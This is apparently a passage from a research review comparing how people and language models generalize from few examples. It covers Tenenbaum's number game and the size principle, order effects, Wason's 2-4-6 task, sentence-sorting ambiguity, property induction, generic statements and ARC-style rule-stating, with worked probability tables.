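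The plain prompt that Padmanabhan and colleagues took from the human experiment is also compatible with weak sampling. Tenenbaum told his participants that the numbers were a random selection from all those the program accepts, but this prompt describes them only as numbers the program "produced". Some people may therefore have applied the size principle weakly or not at all, in which case the group averages would fall between the predictions of the two versions of the model.

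The divergence table shows that a good overall fit to the number game can't establish that people use the size principle, because a Bayesian model without it fits the largest dataset about equally well. This doesn't weaken the evidence from the rectangle task and word learning, where changing the number or source of the examples changed people's answers. To test whether a language model shares this human tendency, researchers should check whether its answers narrow with more examples, rather than rely on which Bayesian model fits them best overall.

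### When being odd and being close both count

Wu and colleagues (September 2026) include a number-game item in which the examples are 15, 39 and 35 and the question is whether 41 belongs. Most people rejected 41, which fits a rule with a range that ends before 41. Three leading models accepted it in every run, as the rule "odd numbers" implies.

The size principle seems at first to favor people. The shortest interval containing the examples, 15 to 39, has 25 members, while there are 50 odd numbers. With three examples, the likelihood of the interval is (50/25)^3, or 8, times that of the odd numbers.

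However, that interval is only one of 930 that contain all three examples, and its prior is low. In Tenenbaum's full model, "odd numbers" is about 120 times as plausible as this interval before any examples appear, so it is still 15 times as plausible after them. Together, the 930 intervals have a posterior of 0.73, and "odd numbers" has the remaining 0.27. The next table shows the results of hypothesis averaging for five numbers.

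| Number | Inside the range 15 to 39 | Odd | Probability in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| 36 | yes | no | 0.73 |
| 40 | no | no | 0.62 |
| 41 | no | yes | 0.80 |
| 71 | no | yes | 0.28 |

The number 41 could fit the rule because it is odd or because it is close enough to 39 to fall within most of the plausible intervals. The standard model of human generalization therefore accepts 41 with a probability of 0.80. The language models also accept it, but most people don't.

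People may have chosen the tightest range around the examples, as the Bayesian model would if it ignored the prior and always picked the smallest hypothesis. People also like round boundaries, which Tenenbaum's model can't capture, and this could have the same effect, since a range that stops at 40 includes 39 but not 41. The item thus reveals a weakness in Tenenbaum's model as much as a difference between people and machines, though a single item is limited evidence.

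Asking about 41 also isn't the best way to separate rules from similarity, because a respondent could accept it on either ground. Asking about 36 and 71 would be more informative. A respondent who follows the rule "odd numbers" accepts 71 and rejects 36, and one who goes by closeness does the opposite. If the three models accepted 71 as readily as 41, that would be clear evidence that they follow a rule.

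The analysis by Padmanabhan and colleagues would exclude this set because only one of their 33 rules, "odd numbers", fits it. A preference for rules over similarity would show most clearly in sets like this, where the numbers fit one broad rule but also fall within a compact range.

### Why the studies disagree

Some results show models accepting too much and others show them accepting too little, partly because different models were tested. Llama-3-8B accepted too much in both studies, at least when the software took its most probable answer. GPT-3.5 accepted very little with the plain prompt, and so did DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini after single examples. Since language models differ from people in both directions, it makes little sense to ask whether they accept more or less than people in general.

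o1-mini reasons before answering, which may also affect its answers. The chain-of-thought prompt, which encourages other models to do much the same, lowered GPT-4o's rate of yes answers from 34 to 11 percent, less than half the human rate, and Gemma-2-9B's from 42 to 12 percent. But it raised the rates of Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, so reasoning doesn't make every model more cautious.

Different ways of summarizing the human answers explain more of the conflict. In Tenenbaum's study, most ratings after a single example were below 0.5 but clearly above zero. If a similar minority of people in the larger dataset accepted each number, a majority vote would record "no" for nearly every number except the example. People would then seem to accept only the example, as o1-mini does. The most striking difference that Bazigaran and Sohn report could therefore almost disappear under the scoring that Padmanabhan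 and colleagues use.

The two scores also lead to opposite conclusions about cautious models. If a model repeats the examples and rejects everything else, it shows a preference for the smallest rule on Padmanabhan and colleagues' first measure but a large departure from people in Bazigaran and Sohn's comparison. A researcher using only one measure could therefore describe the same model as sensitive to suspicious coincidences or as unable to generalize, depending on the measure.

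Differences in prompts make it even harder to compare how much people and models rely on similarity. Tenenbaum's participants read four sample concepts before they began, two of which were ranges of numbers. Kevin Ellis's *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) used a language model to propose rules, with a prompt that included the same four concepts, among them "between 30 and 45". The plain prompt in Padmanabhan and colleagues' study mentions no sample concepts. Their other two prompts mention only mathematical properties, which could lead a model to ignore ranges. A preference for rules under such prompts could come from the prompt, from training or from both. Running the same model with and without the original sample concepts would help separate the two effects.

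Despite these differences, the studies agree on three points. Models without special help did not fully reproduce the human pattern of spreading answers over close and mathematically related numbers after one example and settling on a rule after several. The more capable models came closer to people when they had more examples, clearly for o1-mini and slightly for GPT-4o with the plain prompt. Being able to identify the relevant arithmetic properties was not enough, since GPT-4o could identify almost all of them but didn't use them as people do until a prompt mentioned them.

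These conclusions apply to old models, since every model in the two 2025 studies first came out in 2024 or earlier and much stronger ones have appeared since. CogGym covers models released up to April 2026, but its overall scores are averages over 258 experiments and could easily obscure how a model behaves in the number game. Its item with 15, 39 and 35 suggests that recent models can still differ sharply from people when a rule and a range both fit the examples. Because that item gives three examples, it can't show whether recent models still generalize as little from one example as o1-mini did.

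## Order effects and confirmation bias in people and models

The Bayesian model of the number game multiplies the likelihoods of the examples, so their order doesn't affect its conclusion. The order often does affect the conclusions people reach. People also tend to test a guess on cases that fit it, which can keep them from discovering that the guess is wrong. Language models test their guesses in a similar way, but there is much less evidence on whether the order of examples affects them as it affects people.

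### One number shown early or late

In *Online learning of symbolic concepts* (2017), Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman showed people the numbers in a concept one at a time and asked which other numbers belonged. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes the two orders in which the numbers were shown and the results of each.

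| Position of 31 | Numbers in the order shown | What people concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 | Numbers around 30 |
| Late | 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39 | Multiples of three |

Both orders contain the same seven numbers, and neither conclusion fits them well. "Multiples of three" excludes 31, which people ignored when it came late. "Numbers around 30" includes all seven but doesn't explain why six of them are multiples of three. Only seven of the 19 numbers from 21 to 39 are multiples of three, so seven random draws from that range would include at least six multiples of three only about once in 80 tries. An ideal learner would weigh these two problems the same way regardless of order.

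The effect makes sense if people keep only a few hypotheses in mind and look for new ones when those fail. When 31 comes early, it rules out "multiples of three" at the second number. The later numbers all fit a slightly wider range around 30, so the learner has no reason to reconsider. When 31 comes late, the learner has already seen five multiples of three and may have stopped thinking about ranges. Dismissing 31 as an oddity is then easier than starting again. Psychologists call this a *garden path*, a term they also use for sentences that readers misinterpret at first.

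Thaker and colleagues tested this explanation by asking some participants to memorize three other numbers during the task. The extra load made people hold more strongly to their early guess, which is consistent with their having less memory for alternatives. It made almost no difference when 31 came early, so the effect must come mainly from people who saw 31 late. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduce this effect with a sequential model that keeps fewer hypotheses.

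People could also have a good reason to give early examples more weight, because a teacher might start with the clearest cases. But it is hard to see why memorizing three numbers would make learners expect this more, so limited capacity is the better explanation here.

Order also affects which rules people can discover. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) reports four experiments in which people learned different concepts from the same evidence when they saw it in different orders. People who could work out a simple idea first often went on to find a more complex one. When people saw the same examples in reverse, many failed and settled on complicated rules that fitted only those examples. The paper proposes that people store a simple idea once they have found it and use it to build more complex ones.

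These effects complicate the human baseline. If half of a group sees 31 early and half sees it late, about half the group may accept 32, even though most people in each half are fairly sure of their answer. The split would look like uncertainty but come from the order of presentation.

### Does order affect language models in the same way?

For these two sequences, Piriyakulkij and colleagues compare people with their own system and with Thaker and colleagues' model, but not with a language model given just the numbers. Whether such a model would infer different rules from the two orders remains open.

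In other tasks, language models show a *primacy effect*, giving early information more influence. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that a language model choosing from a list of labels picked the ones at the top too often. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) tests ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a version of a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which early adjectives influenced people's impressions of a person more than later ones did. But a model that favors the top of a list, or the first adjective in a description, won't necessarily hold on to an early rule when later numbers count against it.

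A direct test would give a model both sequences and ask about 32 and 60. A respondent who has settled on "numbers around 30" accepts 32 and rejects 60, while one who has settled on "multiples of three" does the opposite. The timing of the questions would matter, because a model that sees all seven numbers at once can compare every rule with the whole set. If it instead has to answer after each number, which is the procedure that resembles what people did, its earlier answers stay in the prompt, and it may repeat them to stay consistent.

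### The 2-4-6 task

Unlike the number game, in which the experimenter chooses the examples, Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task (1960) lets people choose their own, which shows how they test a guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the procedure. Wason told each participant that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. Participants then proposed their own triples, wrote down their reason for each one, and learned whether it fitted. They could announce a rule at any time and carry on if it was wrong. A session ended when the participant found the rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

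Suppose the rule is any three numbers in increasing order, and a participant guesses "numbers that go up by two". The participant tries 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, gets a yes each time, and announces the wrong rule with some confidence. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

Only six of the 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt, though 21 found it eventually. Wason calculated the ratio of proposed triples that contradicted a participant's current guess to those that fitted it. The ratio was 1.79 for participants whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong. Among people who had failed once, it was 0.50 for those who succeeded at the second announcement and 0.19 for those who didn't.

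Many psychologists took these results as evidence of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for a belief instead of evidence that could refute it. Klayman and Ha (1987) replied that a positive test strategy, their term for testing cases that fit a guess, is not in itself a bias. Such a test can refute the guess in some cases, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule.

| The true rule, compared with the guess | Can a compatible test refute the guess? | Can an incompatible test refute it? |
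|---|---|---|
| Narrower (guess "increasing", truth "up by two") | yes | no |
| Broader (guess "up by two", truth "increasing") | no | yes |
| Partly overlapping (guess "up by two", truth "all even") | yes | yes |

Compatible tests are often the better choice when a rule covers only a small share of all cases. Suppose the guess and the true rule each cover ten of the numbers from 1 to 100, and five numbers belong to both. A number chosen at random from inside the guess refutes it half the time, compared with five times in 90, or about 6 percent, for a number chosen from outside. Wason's participants failed because the true rule was much broader than their guesses, so every compatible test had to produce a yes.

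The size principle helps explain why participants guessed so narrowly. There are 161,700 increasing triples of numbers from 1 to 100, and only 96 of them go up by two each time. If 2-4-6 were drawn at random from the triples that fit the rule, it would favor "up by two" over "increasing" by nearly 1,700 to 1, assuming both rules were equally plausible beforehand. But Wason picked the triple himself, so it misled anyone who treated it as a typical example. The participants' first guess was therefore reasonable, but they made the mistake of testing it only with triples that fit it.

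### Language models on the 2-4-6 task

Jhaveri and colleagues (April 2026) gave language models a larger version of Wason's task. Each game starts with three whole numbers between −99 and 100 that fit four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of three. A language model wrote most of the rules. One rule in each group of four came from human descriptions of number sets, including those in Bigelow and Piantadosi's dataset.

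In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess at the rule, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the rule. It gets no feedback on its guesses, and a game counts as a success if any of them is right. To classify each proposed triple, the researchers had another model turn the stated guess into a short program that checked whether the triple fit the guess.

In one example from the paper, the hidden rule is "all even" and the starting triple is (12, −36, −36). The model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. It tests (2, 4, 4) and (4, 6, 6), gets a yes both times and keeps its guess. Testing (2, 4, 6) would have refuted the guess, because that triple fits the rule even though its last two numbers differ.

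The researchers tested eleven model versions from 2024 and 2025, six that reason at length before answering and five that answer directly. Three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 appear in both groups. Every version made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Success ranged from 6 percent of the 80 games for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Respondents | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
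|---|---|
| People whose first announcement was right | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-14B without reasoning | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 |
| People whose first announcement was wrong | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.14 |

All eleven versions had much lower ratios than Wason's most successful participants, and three had lower ratios than the people who failed at first. The comparison is rough because the people worked from one triple towards one very broad rule, while the models faced 16 rules of very different breadth. People also chose when to announce a rule, whereas the models had to state one before every test. Jhaveri and colleagues did not run their version with new participants, so there is no human baseline on the same items. The results show that models prefer compatible tests, but not whether the preference is stronger or weaker than in people.

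Klayman and Ha's objection also affects how we should interpret the ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are, such as "at least one odd number", which covers seven eighths of the possible triples, but "all cubes" covers only 729 of eight million. If the hidden rule is "all cubes" and a model has guessed "at least one odd number", nearly every compatible test will refute the guess. An incompatible test will refute it only if all three numbers are even cubes, such as 8, 64 and 0, which is true of only 125 of the million incompatible triples. A model is therefore right to prefer compatible tests in this game, but it would be classed as biased under the ratio.

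#### What made the models test differently

The team tried two instructions that psychologists had developed to help people with Wason's task. For "Think-in-Opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of the last triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. For "Dual-Goal", they told it to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. Every triple that isn't DAX is MED, so a triple that would have received a "no" becomes an example of a rule the model is trying to find. The table gives averages across the individual models' results.

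| Instruction | Success without reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 0.44 | 42% | 0.30 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 25% | 0.50 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Dual-Goal | 13% | 0.46 | 57% | 0.65 |

The paper's headline result, a rise in success from 42 to 56 percent, matches only the results for the reasoning versions, averaged over both instructions. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped slightly, Dual-Goal lowered success, and the ratio did not change significantly. A model may need to reason about what an opposite case would be before it can benefit from the instructions.

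Within each group, the versions with higher ratios tended to find more rules. The pattern reversed between the groups, as reasoning raised the success of all three Qwen3 models but lowered their ratios, from 0.72 to 0.19 for Qwen3-14B. Some of the incompatible tests made without reasoning may have been slips, where the model proposed a triple without checking it against its own guess, and the ratio can't distinguish these from deliberate attempts to refute the guess.

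Training also changed how models tested, so the habit is not a fixed limit on what they can do. The researchers trained the smallest Qwen3 model to imitate the tests the largest one proposed under Think-in-Opposites. With the standard instruction, the small model's success rate then nearly tripled and its ratio more than doubled. Training a model on its own tests under the same instruction also helped with a different puzzle, finding out which objects switch on a machine.

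### Children and model-based agents with a misleading hint

Sometimes the first guess comes from someone else. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyse an experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. Each key opened a box if its number matched the number of shapes on the box. The children first watched a video in which a teacher said that keys open boxes of the same color, and opened the red box with the red key. The demonstration was ambiguous because the red key also carried the number 1 and the red box had one moon on it, so both rules explained why the box opened. The color rule was wrong for the other four boxes.

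Sixty-six percent of the children opened all five boxes, but only 15 percent applied the true rule to new boxes. A patient child could open every box by trial and error without learning the rule, because there are only 65 combinations of key and box. The task asked the children to open the boxes and never required them to explain why a key worked. Most children did end up with some rule, since only 26 showed no clear preference for one when they chose keys for the new boxes.

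Qin and colleagues (May 2026) compared the children with agents built on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. In these agents, the language model writes each hypothesis as a short program that predicts which keys open which boxes. A separate algorithm uses the programs to choose the next key and prompts the language model to revise any programs that fit the results badly.

Agents, like children, sometimes opened every box without finding the true rule. In one run, GPT-5.2 added the true rule to the teacher's color rule instead of replacing it, so its final program matched numbered keys by number and the rest by color. The DeepSeek agent never found the true rule, even with a full description of the boxes.

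The children and agents differed more in how they explored. Every agent began with the color rule, but 21 of the 100 children tried a key of a different color first. The shape count was visible only to someone who picked up a box. Agents that had to inspect the boxes tried keys first, then examined the boxes systematically after a few failures. Thirty children never examined a box, and 22 examined one before trying any key. Children also often retried a key on the same box after it had failed. Qin and colleagues attribute this to doubt about the evidence, since a lock may be stiff. Their model of the children fits worse if it treats every failure as conclusive.

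The children struggled to find a better rule once the first had failed, which differs from the confirmation bias Wason studied. The color rule predicts that the white key will open the white box, so trying that key, a compatible test, refutes the rule immediately. The agents' results can't show how a language model would choose its own tests, because the separate algorithm chose the keys. The agents' task also differed from the children's, since the agents read a written description instead of handling the boxes, and some versions stated that the right key might fail.

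### Shared errors and their causes

People and models both make too few incompatible tests when the hidden rule is broad, and both can complete a task with an explanation that is only partly right. Their reasons may differ, just as two respondents with high error consistency may use different procedures. People may prefer compatible tests because these usually work in everyday life, where most rules cover few cases. A model may have picked up the preference from text written by people. The task format could also encourage it, because the model proposes a triple just after writing down a rule, and a triple that fits the rule is an obvious continuation. Researchers could check this by asking for the triple before the rule. If the preference then disappeared, it would come largely from the format.

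Instructions designed for people also work on language models, but this doesn't show that both favor compatible cases for the same reason. An instruction to test opposite cases should change the tests of anyone who follows it, whatever caused the bias. It is equally hard to interpret why the agents kept to the color rule. Children may believe a teacher because adults are usually right, while the agents may have kept to the rule because developers train language models to follow the prompt.

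Some evidence suggests that similar order effects can have different origins. Wang and colleagues argue that language models inherit the primacy effect from human text. But *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* reports the effect in networks with a different design, trained in a way meant to keep out human biases. If people's order effects in the number game come from limited memory, giving them a written list of the numbers seen so far should weaken those effects. A language model already has that list in its prompt, so if it still chose a different rule when 31 came early, the cause would have to be something other than limited memory.

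## Ambiguous tasks beyond number concepts

Numbers are unusual material for studying generalization because every rule in the number game covers a known set of items, and anyone can check whether 32 is a power of two. With sentences, animals and pictures, it is harder to list the candidate rules and to measure how many items each one covers, but this material is closer to what people put in prompts. Experiments that use it can help separate general differences between people and models from those specific to numbers.

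### Sentences that fit two rules

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues had people and models sort sentences into two groups, X and Y. Each sentence had two features, and the examples did not always show which feature determined the group.

| Sentence | Group |
|---|---|
| The student was not in the hotel lobby. | X |
| Lebron James is in the theatre. | Y |
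| Christopher Nolan could not be in the house. | X if the rule is about negation, Y if it is about proper names |

The first two sentences differ in both features, so they fit either rule. Other tasks paired people or animals with indoor or outdoor places, and religious or secular leaders with "he" or "she". Respondents read either a clear instruction that named the feature or a vague one that replaced the feature's name with "category withheld".

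With the clear instruction, people made no errors on five of the six features. Two OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did nearly as well. With the vague instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing, except that people scored 100 percent when the intended feature was negation.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people but not to models. The evidence is weak, because at most 51 people saw the vague instruction, or about eight or nine for each feature. If eight people guess, all eight will be right one time in 256, and with six features this will happen for at least one feature about one time in 43. A real preference for negation would also lead people to wrong answers whenever the experimenters meant proper names, because the prompts for the two features look the same under the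 vague instruction.

The size principle doesn't favor either feature, since each covers half of the sentences. A learner has to wait for a sentence whose group depends on which feature sets the rule. In a second experiment, respondents saw the vague instruction and up to 20 sentences, and learned the correct group after each one. The features varied independently, so each sentence after the first had an even chance of distinguishing them. The chance that both features still fit all the examples after five sentences was (1/2)^4, or about 6 percent.

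In this experiment, text-davinci-002 was significantly more accurate than the 96 human participants, though much less accurate than an ideal learner. The team warns against calling this superhuman, because participants may have become tired or distracted. OpenAI's davinci, a large model without the human-feedback training, was less accurate than the participants.

After training on 272 examples from four of the six tasks, davinci no longer did worse than text-davinci-002 on the other two. Training on similar examples in which only one feature varied did not help, so the benefit came from the ambiguity of the training examples.

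Even the best models often couldn't name the feature they were using. After 20 sentences, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 what the withheld category was. The models sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper names, but struggled with the other features.

The same ambiguity can occur in ordinary work. In another test, the prompt showed two commands that created online storage for people with Japanese names, both in a data-center region in Japan. The model then had to write the command for someone with a non-Japanese name, such as Margaret Richards. The examples fit both "always use this region" and "choose a region that suits the name". Text-davinci-002 switched regions far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. When the prompt included one more example, with a name of the same origin as the test name, the model was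 almost always right.

These models are now several generations old, but the experimental design is still useful because the experimenters can change the intended rule without changing the examples.

### Properties that categories share

The size principle applies to categories of animals because, unlike the features in those sentences, they differ greatly in size. In a *property induction* task, people learn that one or more categories have an unfamiliar property, then judge whether another category has it too. When told that robins and blue jays have property P, most people think sparrows are more likely than geese to have it.

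*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared 110 people with GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The people and models chose the stronger argument in each pair. The 792 pairs covered three domains (mammals, birds and vehicles) and 11 effects that psychologists had described in 1990. The table gives the number of domains in which each group significantly preferred the argument that the theory predicts.

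| Predicted effect | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins and blue jays support "sparrows" better than "geese" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hippos and hamsters support "all mammals" better than hippos and rhinos | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding rabbits to crows and peacocks weakens "all birds" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding orangutans to flies weakens "bees" | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 also agreed with people on several effects missing from the table. For example, both rated a typical bird such as a robin as better support for a conclusion about all birds than a penguin. GPT-3.5 often seemed to respond to the order of the two arguments. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because the researchers tried four prompts and reported the one that worked best.

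The disagreement is clearest in the last row. In all three domains, GPT-4 significantly preferred the argument with the extra category. Its explanations often relied on the idea that more examples must make a conclusion stronger.

#### Why another example can weaken a conclusion

Psychologists call this effect *premise non-monotonicity*. The size principle predicts it most clearly when the extra example is similar to the first. Suppose a property belongs either to the five big cats or to all 50 mammals on a list, and "all mammals" starts out ten times as probable. Under strong sampling, learning that tigers have the property makes the two possibilities equally likely, because a random draw from the smaller set is ten times as likely to be tigers. Learning that lions have it too makes "big cats" ten times as likely as "all mammals", whose probability falls to 9 percent. Under weak sampling,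 the lions would leave the odds unchanged, just as extra Dalmatians do when the visitor picks the animals.

The items Han and colleagues tested are different because the extra example comes from another category. Suppose there are three hypotheses about which animals have the property: ten insects, all 100 animals on a list, or a mixed group of ten animals that includes flies and orangutans but not bees. Their prior probabilities are 50, 40 and 10 percent, respectively. The table compares the two cases.

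| Known to have the property | Conclusion | Strong sampling | Weak sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers | All mammals | 50% | 91% |
| Tigers and lions | All mammals | 9% | 91% |
| Flies | Bees | 84% | 90% |
| Flies and orangutans | Bees | 4% | 80% |

The orangutan example rules out the hypothesis "insects", which was the best reason to expect bees to have the property. Confidence that bees have it therefore falls under both assumptions, but much further under strong sampling.

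The researchers conclude that GPT-4 may fail to reason about how someone chose the examples. The bee items can't establish this, because a learner who ignored how they were chosen could also lose confidence. GPT-4's mistake seems more basic, since it treated the orangutan as extra support when that example ruled out the most relevant hypothesis. A test with tigers and lions would be more direct. The researchers informally tried a few items of this kind, such as using three kinds of bear instead of one as evidence about buffalo, and report that GPT-4 may often struggle with them.

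In the second row of the first table, GPT-4 matches the theory more closely than people do. It preferred varied examples in two domains, while people preferred them in none. Its training data probably included the well-known 1990 paper that describes these effects, so it may have learned some of them from accounts of earlier experiments.

### "Bears", "all bears" and "some bears"

The wording of a fact also affects how far people extend it. "Bears have the T9 hormone" is a *generic* statement, which describes a kind as a whole but allows exceptions, so a particular bear may not have the hormone. In a 2002 study by Susan Gelman and colleagues, adults and children aged four and over extended a property to a new animal most readily after statements about "all bears", less after statements about "bears" and least after statements about "some bears".

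Padmanabhan, Song and Misra repeated the experiment in January 2026 with models that accept both text and pictures (*Bears, all bears, and some bears*). They typically gave a model one of the three statements and a picture of a bear, then asked whether that bear had the hormone.

The children in the original study first took tests to check that they could recognize the animals and understood "all" and "some". The researchers gave ten models similar tests, and only the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL passed. Both then showed the human order in 12,000 text questions and in 60,000 questions with pictures.

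This study is a good example of giving people and models the same preliminary checks, but the order of three averages is a lenient standard. Anyone who understands the words should put "all" above "some", so the new finding is that the generic falls between them, which would happen by chance one time in three. The order also doesn't show whether the models were as confident as people, and the researchers collected no new human answers.

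The models extended generic statements less readily to individual objects than to individual animals. This is plausible because people use generics mostly about animals, but the team knows of no human experiment that tested objects this way.

### The rule behind a correct answer

In most of these tasks, researchers infer a participant's rule from their answers, but they can also ask the participant to state it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles organized around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

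Models' accuracy on these puzzles has risen steeply. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people scored 91 percent on ConceptARC and GPT-4 scored 25 percent. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 could match people. However, a high score doesn't show which rule a model used, because several rules can produce the same grid.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked three models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. They compared the models' rules with rules that people had written for an earlier study, and classed each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but uses a different idea) or incorrect (it doesn't fit the examples).

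In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colors and must return the one in the middle. One person wrote a rule that selected the middle color. Claude Sonnet 4's rule instead found the colors that appeared least often, sorted their number codes in ascending order and took the second. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer, but it would fail on many other rows.

People saw the grids as pictures, while the models received them as tables of numbers, with each color coded as a digit from 0 to 9. The models could also run Python code.

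| Respondents | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

The human figure of 73 percent counts only first attempts, which may explain why it is lower than the earlier 91 percent. About 19 percent of the rules for people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the share of such rules for people would rise to 26 percent, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the difference between people and models less certain than it appears in the table.

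The choice of measure affects how o3 ranks against people. When all correct grids count, o3 scores 76 percent and people score 73 percent. When correct grids count only if they come with an intended rule, o3 scores at most 55 percent and people score between 54 and 68 percent, depending on how unclear rules are counted.

#### Are the stated rules good evidence?

Beger and colleagues checked whether models used the rules they stated. More than 90 percent of the grids examined matched the stated rule, including grids that were wrong. Classifying the rules required judgment, but four people who independently classified 192 rules agreed on about 85 percent of them.

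The difference in format is a more serious problem. The tables of numbers given to models show the order of the color codes, which the pictures given to people don't, so a rule that sorts the numbers is reasonable for a model. Nobody has tested whether people would use such rules if they saw the tables. Beger and colleagues accept this but reply that they are challenging a claim about models, because others had taken high scores on the same tables as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their results undermine that claim, but they can't show how much of the difference between people and models would remain if both were given the same format.

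Grid accuracy fell sharply when the models were given pictures, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. O3 stated the rule for 40 percent of the puzzles and produced the correct grid for 29 percent, while Gemini did so for 24 and 6 percent. The models sometimes identified the right idea but got details such as the size of the grid wrong. Grid accuracy therefore understates how often models find the intended rule when given pictures, whereas it overstates this when they are given numbers.

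The team also ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, and the stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. An unintended rule is therefore better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it will solve a particular puzzle.

#### One rule, ten new grids

A rule that fits a few examples by accident should fail on some new cases, so another way to detect such rules is to test each puzzle on more cases. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each. The best of the recent open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the test grids right. It got at least one grid right in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten right in only 23 percent.

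If the model's errors had fallen at random, it would have completed only about 1 percent of the puzzles. The errors were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, which would happen if the model found a sound rule for some and a faulty one for others. Some puzzles may also have rules that are harder to apply, even once they are clear. Even a solver that always found the right rule would complete only 60 percent of the puzzles if it made mistakes on 5 percent of the grids. Asking the model to state its rule as well would help to separate these explanations.

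The researchers reviewed every puzzle and corrected the 6 percent in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples were ambiguous. But people decided what counted as ambiguous, and a reviewer is unlikely to think of a rule about the second-lowest code among the rarest colors. Examples that seem clear to a person may therefore still leave a model with several possible rules.

One small model that the team trained from scratch on the puzzles completed 2 percent of them with three examples of each and 58 percent with 24. With more examples, a wrong rule is more likely to conflict with at least one of them before the test begins.

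### Which differences recur

When they see only a few examples, people and models often favor different rules, whatever the material. People attend to objects in grids, perhaps to negation in sentences, and to ranges with round endpoints in the number game. Models make more use of codes, cell positions and arithmetic properties. Part of this difference may come from the form in which models receive the task.

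In several domains, models were also better at stating a rule than applying it, or the reverse. GPT-4o could identify the properties of numbers but made little use of them without help, and o3 could describe a change to a picture but couldn't make it. The text-davinci models, by contrast, sorted sentences by a feature they often couldn't name. A test that scores only answers, or only stated rules, will miss one of these failures.

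Models tend to do better when there are few possible rules or the prompt supplies them. This was true of the sentences with two features and of GPT-4o when it received a list of number properties. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, which used a game with only four hypotheses. One of four buttons lights up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, and the player tries some buttons before naming the biased one. People succeeded in about 61 percent of games, compared with 68 percent for the best possible strategy. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people, but almost all of them were significantly worse at choosing which button to try. Poor choices of what to test also kept models from finding the rule in the 2-4-6 task.

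It is less clear whether models generally ignore how someone chose the examples. GPT-4 treated more categories as more support, and most models in the number game made little use of suspicious coincidences under the plain prompt. Both results are consistent with models ignoring how the examples were chosen. However, the formal experiment on categories didn't include the case that would show this most directly, and its models date from 2023 or earlier.

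The missing effect of closeness seems more specific to numbers. O1-mini showed little of the gradual decline that people show around nearby numbers, whereas GPT-4 was sensitive to similarity between animals. In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, 610 people rated single arguments. When the conclusion was about a particular kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted their ratings nearly as well as a psychological model built on human similarity judgments. Text describes at length how animals resemble each other, so a language model may learn more about those similarities than about the closeness of 16 and 17. But these results come from two different models, so the material may not be the only cause of the difference.

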